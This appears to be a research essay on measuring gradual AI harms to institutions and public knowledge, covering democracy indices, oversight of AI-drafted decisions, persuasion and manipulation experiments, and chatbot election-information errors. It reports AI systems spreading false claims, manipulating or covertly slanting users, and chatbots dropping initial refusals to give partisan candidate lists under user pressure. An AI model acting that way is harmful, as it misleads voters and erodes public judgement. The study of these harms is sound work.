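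Experts also had no common baseline for counting harm. One gave the example of formulas that overestimate kidney function for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all of those deaths or only the excess over the deaths expected under the likely alternative, such as an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover. Health statisticians face the same choice of counterfactual, but in the survey each expert had to make it alone.

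A separate question, which did not use the severity scale, asked all the experts, whatever their specialism, to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). "Loss of consensus reality" means that people no longer share enough facts to argue about the same world. Gradual political and epistemic harms ranked near the top when experts did not have to assign them severity levels.

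Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may worry more about risks outside their field, or that the scale may not fully capture what concerns them. The second explanation is plausible here because the scale has no column for lost skills or weaker judgement. One participant described overreliance as a gradual erosion that develops silently and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI.

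The scale may make the scores of slow harms too low or too high. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts could picture its thresholds more easily for security risks than for gradual social and economic change, which would lower the scores of slow harms. The low financial threshold for catastrophe would raise the scores of slow harms that cost money. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the study is better evidence that specialists take gradual harms seriously than it is of how severe those harms would be.

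### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They judged AI users and "affected stakeholders", meaning people subject to AI decisions whether or not they use AI, to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks. They gave affected stakeholders only minimal to moderate responsibility for most risks. They assigned developers of general-purpose models high or primary responsibility for nearly every risk, and consistently rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high. They considered companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable group.

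Information, finance and national security ranked as the most vulnerable of 14 economic sectors. Health care also scored high for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Hotels, restaurants and farming scored lower but were still exposed to job displacement and other broad social effects.

The agreement on responsibility is less firm than the ratings suggest. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for one score to cover all three, though different groups can have each. On job losses, one expert compared chatbot makers to manufacturers of solar cells, whom nobody expects to look after unemployed coal miners, and argued that call centres that adopt chatbots should take care of the workers they displace. A developer may contribute to such a loss without having the duty or the means to repair it. Saeri and colleagues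 accept that much of the disagreement about responsibility concerns values, so more data would not resolve it.

In its summary of the study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that safeguards on AI models may not be enough for risks from market concentration or the replacement of human labour. These risks may also call for competition policy and labour protections, which no AI company can provide.

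### Broader bands and broader definitions

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) tries to handle the uncertainty that a five-level scale conceals. It adapts a method that engineers developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft. In a nuclear plant, engineers identify the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and estimate how likely each is. For AI, Wisakanto and colleagues trace paths from a system's capabilities to harms that spread through society, and they ask assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

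Because advanced AI has so little history, they argue for estimating likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact figures. Bands avoid false precision, but they also make the exchange rates between harms vague. Suppose a scale places 100 to 1,000 deaths in the same band as a loss of $1 billion to $10 billion. Comparing 1,000 deaths with $1 billion gives $1 million per death, while comparing 100 deaths with $10 billion gives $100 million, so two assessors could both read the scale correctly and use values a hundred times apart.

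Tracing causal paths clearly helps with diffuse harm because an assessor can write down how an AI system might weaken a court even if no single failure does so. Estimating the probabilities is harder. A nuclear engineer can often test a valve or look up how often such valves fail, but nobody has comparable failure rates for judges' independence or readers' trust. The analysis can therefore make a guess easier to inspect but not much more accurate.

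*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, broadens the definition of severe harm but does not propose a standard severity scale. Its "intolerable" risks include inequality, economic loss, severe harm to public safety and human rights, and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm can come from one act of misuse, a chain of related events or several failures at once. The paper's eight categories include discrimination, manipulation and socioeconomic disruption alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

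An early, narrower draft from November 2024 defined its categories by the dangerous capabilities that people could misuse. After workshops with companies, academics and officials, Raman and colleagues concluded that the most likely insidious risks would come from the cumulative effect of many AI systems in important areas of life. Their examples are unchecked workplace automation and large-scale algorithmic discrimination, either of which could cause widespread economic loss and deepen inequality.

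To set thresholds, they recommend comparing a model with a suitable base case, estimating both the likelihood and severity of the harm, and adding qualitative judgement where quantitative evidence is weak. They also recommend a margin of safety and would accept thresholds that are "good, not perfect". This advice works best where a bad outcome can be measured in a recognised unit, such as deaths from a pathogen. For an unwelcome change in social norms, a company would first have to decide what to count and who judges whether the change is unwelcome.

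## Measuring the erosion of institutions

Political scientists have spent decades trying to measure the condition of elections, courts and the press numerically, while AI severity scales mostly describe it in words. One political science dataset sets a numerical threshold for when a slow decline counts. These tools suit a decline like case B, in which a democracy's score falls from 0.80 to 0.60 over ten years, but they don't show what caused it.

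### What counts as erosion

*Institutional erosion* is the loss of an institution's ability to do its job, or of other people's ability to hold it to account. A tax office erodes if it can no longer work out what people owe. It also erodes if it still does this well but taxpayers can no longer find out why it charged them or get a mistake corrected.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, divides the work of institutions into three stages. Citizens submit votes, complaints and lawsuits, officials turn them into decisions, and the public learns of the decisions and the reasons for them. The paper counts both damage at any stage and breaks between stages, such as when an agency collects thousands of public comments and ignores them all.

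Institutional erosion is different from public distrust. People may distrust an honest court because a politician attacks it every week, or trust a corrupt one because state television praises it. Erosion also differs from a policy that one side hates. A government that halves welfare payments may do great harm, but it has not eroded institutions if courts can still review the cuts and voters can still vote the government out.

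A coup that closes parliament overnight is a discrete catastrophe, but it can be connected to the gradual erosion of institutions. In *Episodes of regime transformation*, Maerz, Edgell and colleagues found that when coups happen during a democracy's decline, they typically come towards the end. More than a third of the declines that destroyed a democracy included at least one coup.

### How V-Dem scores a democracy

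The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, publishes some of the most widely used democracy scores. Its March 2026 release covers 182 countries up to 2025. As Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, explain, its Electoral Democracy Index combines five components, each scored from 0 to 1:

index = ½ × (O × S × C × A × E) + ½ × (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + E/4)

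O is the extent to which voters choose their officials, S is the share of adults with the right to vote, C is clean elections, A is freedom of association and E is freedom of expression. Every component is essential in the first half of the formula, because a zero in any of them makes the product zero. In the second half, strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. V-Dem's researchers saw merit in both approaches and gave them equal weight.

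Suppose a country scores 1 for O and S and 0.9 for the rest, which gives an index of 0.83. If the government then censors the press until freedom of expression falls to 0.5, and nothing else changes, the index drops by about 0.21 to 0.62. This is roughly the entire decline in case B. The second half of the formula alone would have fallen by only 0.10.

O and S are based largely on facts that researchers can look up. The other three depend on experts, usually academics, who answer narrow questions about a country they know. For example, they rate violence between civilians around an election on a five-point scale from "widespread" to "peaceful". V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question, including at least three who are citizens or permanent residents of the country.

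V-Dem combines its experts' answers with a statistical model rather than averaging them, because one expert may answer "somewhat" where another would answer "not really". The model assumes that each country has a true level of, say, election violence, and that each expert sees it imperfectly and has a personal standard for each answer. To estimate those standards, V-Dem asks many experts to rate the same fictional cases, and about 600 have also rated at least one other country. The model adjusts for experts who give low marks to everything, and gives less weight to those whose answers fit poorly with everyone else's.

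V-Dem publishes a range around each estimate, and the range is wider when experts disagree or few of them answered. If the model is right, the standard range has a 68% chance of containing the true value.

### A threshold for gradual decline

The Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset turns these yearly scores into dated episodes. Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, set out the rule for declines:

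1. A possible episode starts in the first year in which the index falls by at least 0.01.
2. It counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10.
3. It ends if the country goes five years without another fall of 0.01, gains 0.03 in one year, or gains 0.10 over five years. Researchers then date the end to the last year with a fall of at least 0.01.

They chose five years because that is a typical gap between elections. Here is the rule applied to an invented version of case B, with the total fall counted from the year before the episode starts:

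| Year | Index | Change | Total fall since year 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.795 | −0.005 | – | Too small to start an episode |
| 2 | 0.780 | −0.015 | 0.015 | Possible start |
| 3 | 0.760 | −0.020 | 0.035 | Continues |
| 4 | 0.745 | −0.015 | 0.050 | Continues |
| 5 | 0.750 | +0.005 | 0.045 | Recovery too small to end it |
| 6 | 0.730 | −0.020 | 0.065 | Continues |
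| 7 | 0.690 | −0.040 | 0.105 | Confirmed as an episode |
| 8 | 0.650 | −0.040 | 0.145 | Continues |
| 9 | 0.620 | −0.030 | 0.175 | Continues |
| 10 | 0.600 | −0.020 | 0.195 | Still open |

Researchers can confirm the episode only in year 7, when they date its start to year 2. By year 7, the country has already suffered more than half of the eventual damage. If the decline stopped after year 10 without a clear recovery, researchers would have to wait another five years to declare the episode over.

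The cut-offs can also affect which losses are counted. If the index had jumped by 0.04 in year 5, perhaps after one unusually fair election, the rule would have discarded the earlier losses and started counting again. A country that lost 0.009 every year for twenty years would lose 0.18 without ever starting an episode. In V-Dem's *R/get_eps.R*, the code that applies the rule uses the central estimates and ignores the ranges around them, so noise could start or end an episode.

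Still, this is a working threshold for gradual harm, which AI safety frameworks lack. Maerz and colleagues used it to find 96 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2019. Of the 84 with a known outcome, 65 (77%) ended in the breakdown of democracy, which is a strong reason to take a confirmed episode seriously. But the dataset leaves out declines that stopped before reaching 0.10, so a country two years into a decline is probably in less danger than the 77% suggests.

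Dating the start of a decline also helps analysts look for its causes. Some older datasets record only the year a country stops being a democracy. Maerz and colleagues date Turkey's breakdown to 2014 but the start of its decline to 2007. An analyst who looked for causes only in 2012 and 2013 would miss most of the relevant history.

### Is the recent decline real?

V-Dem's average score for the world has fallen modestly since about 2010. Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) argued that part of this fall might come from experts rating countries more harshly rather than from changes in the countries themselves. If news coverage of democratic decline makes experts everywhere more pessimistic, scores will fall even if nothing else changes.

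Researchers have looked for indicators of democratic decline that depend less on judgement. If leaders were successfully undermining democracy to stay in power, incumbents should be losing fewer elections, but the rate at which they lose has been fairly constant since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders tried to evade their term limits in 60 of the 234 cases in which a limit applied, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000, while the number murdered has fallen since about 2008. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* similarly finds no change, or at most a modest decline, in the average level of democracy.

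Several V-Dem scholars replied. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, concede that their model probably couldn't correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time. But they ran several tests and found little sign that this had happened:

- A general gloom should lower scores almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, only 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 showed no clear change.
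- Gloomy experts might also go back and mark down earlier years. Fewer than 1.4% changed any old score, and those who did showed no consistent pessimism.
- A shared mood should make countries' scores move together, but yearly changes have become, if anything, less uniform.

The second test doesn't rule out the false decline that worries Little and Meng, because an expert could have become stricter about new years without revisiting the old ones. The first test is more persuasive, especially because the declines are concentrated in freedom of expression, censorship and the repression of civil society, and are rarer in areas such as vote-buying. But news coverage could have made experts especially alert to censorship.

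Knutsen and colleagues also criticise the supposedly objective measures. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng use, two people coding the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, so that dataset also depends on human judgement. Little and Meng's combined index is missing at least a quarter of its indicators for 43% of its entries. Modern leaders also often avoid crude fraud, which such indicators detect best. Little and Meng reply that even subtle manipulation should eventually help incumbents win. This is reasonable, but an unpopular government can lose an unfair election, so a steady rate of defeats doesn't prove that elections are as fair as before.

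Both sides accept that some countries have declined, and Little and Meng name Hungary and Venezuela as examples. The size of the global trend remains uncertain. The trend looks worse when researchers weight countries by population, which makes sense for a measure of severity, but Little and Meng show that this result depends heavily on India and China.

### Trust surveys and administrative records

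National democracy scores are too coarse to show what is happening inside a tax office or a county court. Democratic Erosion (2025) recommends using data on individual events to track erosion on the ground, but warns that they are hard to add up and compare across countries. Surveys and administrative records can also show what is happening inside an institution.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
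|---|---|---|
| Trust in the courts | Whether people expect fair treatment | Propaganda can raise trust, and an honest inquiry can lower it |
| Time from filing a case to judgment | Whether courts can cope with their workload | Judges can save time by dismissing difficult cases |
| Audit independence | Whether anyone can expose the government's mistakes | An auditor may have legal independence but no budget |
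| Error rate in decisions | Whether an agency gets cases right | Appeals reveal only the errors that people contest |

Trust surveys are the easiest of these to compare across countries and decades, but they measure opinion, which the definition of erosion leaves out. They are most useful alongside a measure of performance. If trust falls while courts remain quick and accurate, the problem may lie in what people hear about the courts.

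Error rates come closest to measuring whether an institution does its job, if someone checks a random sample. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, people appeal 500 of them, and judges overturn 100. If the agency then charges a fee for appeals, and only 100 people appeal and 30 win, the number of overturned decisions falls by 70% even though the agency's work hasn't improved. If inspectors instead recheck 400 random files and find 24 errors, they can estimate the error rate at 6%, with a margin of about two percentage points.

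### What could connect a decline to AI

None of these measures isolates the share of the damage attributable to AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven ways in which AI could contribute. In one, AI makes it so easy to write to an agency that officials can't read everything they receive. Even if the agency verified every sender's identity, a long and well-argued letter would no longer show that the writer cared enough to spend an evening on it. In another, AI systems make so many decisions, in such obscure ways, that existing auditors can't keep up. In a third, a government buys an AI system, and the rules its developer built in settle questions that elected officials used to decide.

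Some of these problems could arise even if every model behaved as its maker intended, so testing one model before release wouldn't reveal them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven are already visible to some degree, but evidence that a mechanism exists doesn't show how much damage it does.

Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, AI-generated phone calls imitating President Biden reached an estimated 25,000 voters and urged them to save their votes for November. That number doesn't measure how many people stayed home because of the calls. To estimate that effect, researchers would need to compare turnout among voters who received the call with turnout among similar voters who did not.

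The Dutch child-benefit scandal shows that a risk model used in public administration can contribute to serious injustice, but a single scandal provides no comparison group for estimating the model's effect. A causal study of AI in public administration should be feasible, because agencies adopt it at different times. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 8% in offices that adopt an AI system and from 5% to 6% in similar offices that don't. The system then accounts for about two percentage points of the rise, as long as error rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

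Evidence on concentration of power is harder to turn into an estimate. Experts in the Delphi survey rated power centralisation among the most severe AI risks, but their ratings are forecasts. A developer's market share is easy to measure but isn't the same as political power. A more useful indicator might be the share of a government's decisions that officials would have to delay by a month if one supplier withdrew its model.

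The comparison is much harder for whole countries because AI has reached most of them within a few years and many declines started earlier. The dataset of episodes dates the start of India's decline to 2002 and that of the United States to 2015, years before the public had chatbots. Researchers would have to show that a decline sped up or changed after AI arrived, and that it did so more where people used AI more. If all experts have become equally pessimistic, comparing countries would largely cancel out the effect on scores. It would not do so if experts were most pessimistic about the countries that use AI most.

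Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a severity score for AI's harm to democracy that combines the views of different groups. They acknowledge that it still needs testing on documented failures and may miss the erosion of civic trust. Like MIT's tracker, it rates incidents, so it is poorly suited to measuring slow damage.

### Erosion by lawful votes

Suppose a government with a large majority passes four laws over six years. It adds seats to the highest court and fills them, shortens the terms of sitting judges, halves the state auditor's budget, and takes over appointments to the judicial disciplinary board. Every vote is lawful, elections take place on time, and nobody goes to jail.

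Most objective indicators would not detect the change, and they can even point in the wrong direction. Knutsen and colleagues note that Ecuador's president Rafael Correa abolished term limits to seek a third term, while Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them as part of centralising his authority. Trust surveys may not help, since the government's supporters might trust the new court more than the old one.

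The Electoral Democracy Index could miss the change too, because none of its five components covers the courts as such. V-Dem has a separate Liberal Democracy Index, which adds the rule of law and limits on executive power:

liberal index = ¼ × P^1.585 + ¼ × L + ½ × P^1.585 × L

P is the electoral index and L is the score for these legal protections. If P stays at 0.80 while L falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the liberal index falls from 0.72 to 0.54. The episode rule would not count this decline because it uses only the electoral index, but researchers could apply similar thresholds to the liberal index.

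The score still depends on experts judging whether the new laws are erosion or just reforms they dislike. Adding judges, for example, might be a sensible way to clear a backlog. A fair test is whether a law makes it harder for anyone to check or remove the people who passed it. Under this test, an unpopular tax increase would not count as erosion, but letting ministers choose their own auditor would, whichever party is in power.

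### A faster agency that nobody can check

The opposite problem arises when the usual measures improve. Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and officials review each decision before it takes effect. The agency then introduces an AI system that drafts the decisions:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 60 days | 2 days |
| Errors in draft decisions | 6,000 | 3,000 |
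| Share of errors that officials catch | 70% | 20% |
| Errors that reach claimants | 1,800 | 2,400 |

The wait is far shorter and the drafts contain half as many errors, but a third more errors reach claimants. Officials may have stopped reading closely because the drafts are usually right, or they may no longer know the rules well enough to spot a mistake. If a faulty update later raised the number of errors to 10,000, officials would miss 8,000 of them, compared with 3,000 under the old standard of checking.

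A manager who looked only at waiting times and draft errors would call this a success, and many claimants might agree. V-Dem's experts would be unlikely to notice it. To detect the problem, the agency would have to measure how well its officials can check the system, in addition to measuring the system's output. It could plant known errors among the drafts and count how many of them the officials find, or ask officials to decide a random sample of claims without AI and explain their reasons.

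Averaging wait times and oversight into one score would hide the problem, because a very short wait could make up for almost any loss of oversight. That loss also does little visible damage while the system works well, so the agency would need to set a minimum catch rate in advance and slow down or hire more reviewers when officials fall below it.

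## Measuring damage to public knowledge and judgement

Officials who approve an AI system's drafts without noticing the mistakes may still believe they are checking them. Similarly, a whole public could get most of its information from chatbots, feel well informed, and slowly lose the ability to tell when an answer is wrong. Damage to what people know, and to how well they judge what they hear, is called *epistemic degradation*. False information, which ranked high in the Delphi survey, is only one part of it.

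### Four parts and their indicators

| Part | Indicator | Who collects it | A bad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Share of people who accept claims known to be false | NewsGuard and YouGov, in surveys of Americans | The share rises on a fixed list of claims |
| Trust that does not track reliability | Correlation between a source's accuracy and people's trust in it | Academic researchers, in experiments | Close to zero |
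| Loss of skill | Performance on a task without AI | Schools and hospitals, and the OECD for adults' literacy and numeracy | AI users do worse unaided than similar people who never used it |
| Loss of variety | Share of answers that depend on the same few sources | Innovating for the Public Good, for US election questions | A few sources supply most answers, or rival chatbots make the same mistakes |

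One of the four can improve while another gets worse. A student who copies correct answers from a chatbot ends up with true beliefs and less skill. A reader who trusts every website equally has poor judgement even when all the websites happen to be right.

It is easy to mistake a count of false statements for a measure of false belief. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The tests were run by NewsGuard, a company that also rates the reliability of news sites. They don't show how many people believe the claims. Surveys can measure that, but they need to repeat some questions every year. Otherwise, a rise in false belief may only mean that the newer questions used more plausible false claims.

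### How far a conversation moves people

Most of the experimental evidence concerns persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who each talked to one of 19 AI models instructed to change their mind on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, they moved by 9.4 points in the average condition and by an estimated 15.9 points with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

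Claims presented as facts persuaded people more than stories or appeals to moral values did. Models told to supply information shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o focused on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion, because telling a model to fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive. A company that trains a chatbot to win arguments could therefore spread false beliefs even if it doesn't want the chatbot to lie.

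*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human-length messages sent at human speed, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

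These experiments also measured misplaced trust. After each conversation, participants said whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. Their suspicion had almost no correlation (0.05) with the actual share of inaccurate claims. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

These experiments measure the capacity to persuade, which somebody could use well, as a good teacher does, or badly, so persuasion is not damage in itself.

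### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried to separate the bad kind of influence from the rest. They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, for example through fear or false urgency, whereas rational persuasion gives the person evidence to weigh. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant stated a view and then learned about the topic in one of three ways:

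- *No AI*: the participant flipped over cards with arguments that favoured one side.
- *Covert goal*: Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side, with instructions not to deceive or invent facts.
- *Covert goal with manipulation*: the model also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Participants then stated their view again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus on an investment.

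In the policy conversations, a second AI model found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the chatbot's responses when it had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not. But more manipulation did not reliably change more minds. On policy, both versions of the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging another group was associated with more.

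The effects were largest in finance and smallest in health. In health, the chatbot without manipulation instructions strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure, so an assessor can't take a single number from the study and put it on a severity scale.

The cards are a demanding baseline because they were slanted too. The comparison measures the effect of a slanted conversation beyond that of slanted reading, so the total effect of slanted information could be larger. King (2026), writing for DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues accept that studying one-to-one conversations only partly addresses manipulation of a whole society, though they note that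 small individual harms might add up to a large one.

### Lost skill and lost variety

Skill is easier to test, because researchers can take the AI away and see what people can still do. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports such a test with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it. In a later exam without AI, they did 17% worse than those who had practised without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided this loss, so the damage depended on how the students used AI.

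Experienced professionals may lose skill too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

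Neither study tested how well people judge whether a public claim is true, which is the skill that matters most here. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a chatbot for several months, then asking all participants to check a set of news stories without one.

In the best-known experiment on variety, Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from an AI model. Readers thought the AI-assisted stories were better, but those stories resembled one another more. If AI had the same effect on political arguments, each writer would gain and no individual would have a reason to complain, but the public would get a narrower selection of arguments.

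### Chatbots on voting questions

In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products on questions about 63 close races in the US midterm elections. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to match what people ask. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day, for instance.

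Error rates varied more between products than between questions. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The products also refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and NPR also ran its own test. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR asked five chatbots for voting advice while posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. All five declined at first. After a few more prompts, including a claim to be in a hurry, all but Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates.

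The companies disputed how much this matters. OpenAI called NPR's experiment unrepresentative of how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic pointed out that the nonprofit did some of its testing through a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, although the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Anthropic also found that requests for advice on who or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. The share of voters who made such requests could be higher, because one person may have hundreds of conversations.

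Other tests give very different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The States United Democracy Center found that error rates fell from 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in autumn 2025 to zero the following winter. But in the same research, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90% of questions about governors' races, which a stricter marker might have counted as wrong. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that answers can also change with the person asking.

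A harm assessment also needs an estimate of how often a search engine, a neighbour or an old leaflet would have misled the same voters, which Gardner does not give. Chatbots that mislead in 5.9% of answers leave voters worse informed if that baseline is 3%, but better informed if it is 10%.

### From a laboratory to an electorate

A persuasive effect measured in the laboratory carries over to society only if people encounter the message outside the laboratory, the effect lasts, nobody counters the message, and nothing else would have persuaded them anyway.

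**Exposure.** Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a working chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it. For eight weeks, one group's version covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of that group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the site. Even then, 40% never encountered it. The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the true effect could be close to zero. A single open argument at the end of the study moved a comparison group by 0.36 standard deviations. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

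In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. In their 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, they contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

**Counter-persuasion.** If opposing campaigns use equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect could cancel out, but none of these experiments tested that.

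The persuasive effect of chatbots needs to be compared with a baseline without AI, such as the adverts that campaigns already buy. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that winning a vote costs $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. They assumed that adverts are only 1% as effective in real life as in an experiment, the lowest figure that any of their 12 experts gave, but applied no such discount to chatbots. At the median expert's figure of 14%, winning a vote with adverts would cost about $7, well below the chatbot estimate.

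Here is the whole calculation for an invented country with 40 million voters, one month before an election:

1. 5% of voters, or 2 million people, have a persuasive political conversation with a chatbot.
2. Support for one side rises by 10 points among them, which is 200,000 people.
3. 40% of the effect lasts until election day, leaving 80,000.
4. The other side's campaign cancels half of it, leaving 40,000.
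5. Adverts or canvassers would have won over a quarter of these people anyway, leaving 30,000.

Multiplying the laboratory effect by the total number of voters would have given 4 million, more than a hundred times as many. The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Assumption | Range tried | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Share who have the conversation | 1% to 14% | 6,000 to 84,000 |
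| Immediate effect | 9 to 16 points | 27,000 to 48,000 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 15% to 42% | 11,250 to 31,500 |
| Share the other side cancels | 90% to none | 6,000 to 60,000 |
| Share persuaded anyway | 50% to none | 20,000 to 40,000 |

Exposure affects the total most. Its low figure is roughly the response that Chen and colleagues got when they advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms, where 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 held a conversation of at least two messages. Its high figure comes from Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, which reports that one in seven British voters were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote. Nearly 5% had already done so. Counter-persuasion has almost as large an effect, but its range is a guess, and a perfectly matched opponent would bring the total to zero. The model's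 persuasiveness has the smallest effect, though researchers have measured it most carefully.

Hidden persuasion, by contrast, has a tiny average effect but a huge audience. Suppose half of the 40 million voters use a chatbot whose owner has slanted it. A shift of 1 point, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, would move 200,000 people before any fading or pushback, the same number as in step 2 above. But the 95% interval around that 1 point runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the result could be anything from 320,000 people moving away from the owner's position to 740,000 moving toward it. When the average effect is this small, a statistical error of a few points can be larger than the effect itself, and across 20 million people it amounts to hundreds of thousands.

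### Better informed, and wrong together

Suppose people in a country get their facts from many unconnected sources, and each person is wrong about 20% of factual questions. Then everyone switches to a single chatbot that is wrong about 10%. The average citizen now holds half as many false beliefs, so the first indicator improves.

But the pattern of errors has changed. Before the switch, about four people in five knew the right answer to any given question, so the majority was almost always right and anyone who was wrong would soon meet someone who disagreed. Now everyone gets the same ten questions in a hundred wrong. If one of those is whether a bank is sound or an election was fair, the country may act on the mistake before anybody challenges it.

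It doesn't take a monopoly to produce this result. If a share *s* of the public relies on the chatbot and the rest are wrong 20% of the time as before, then on a question the chatbot gets wrong, the share of people who are wrong is:

*s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*)

This passes one half when *s* reaches 37.5%. From then on, the majority is wrong whenever the chatbot is.

The example makes the past look better than it was, because people who shared newspapers, churches and party leaders also shared errors. A single source is also easier to fix, since one update can correct an answer for everybody, but it is easier to corrupt as well. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed because the insertions were so clumsy. Outsiders can also exploit a widely used chatbot, and ISD's *Chatbots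 and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes how they target topics with little authoritative information.

Competition between chatbots protects the public only if they make different mistakes, and error rates alone don't show whether they do. If Claude gets a third of voting questions wrong and ChatGPT gets a tenth wrong, both would be wrong on about 3% of questions if their errors were unrelated, but on 10% if Claude also got every one of ChatGPT's missed questions wrong. Testers could calculate this overlap from answers they have already collected, and it would be a more useful measure of variety than the number of chatbots on the market.

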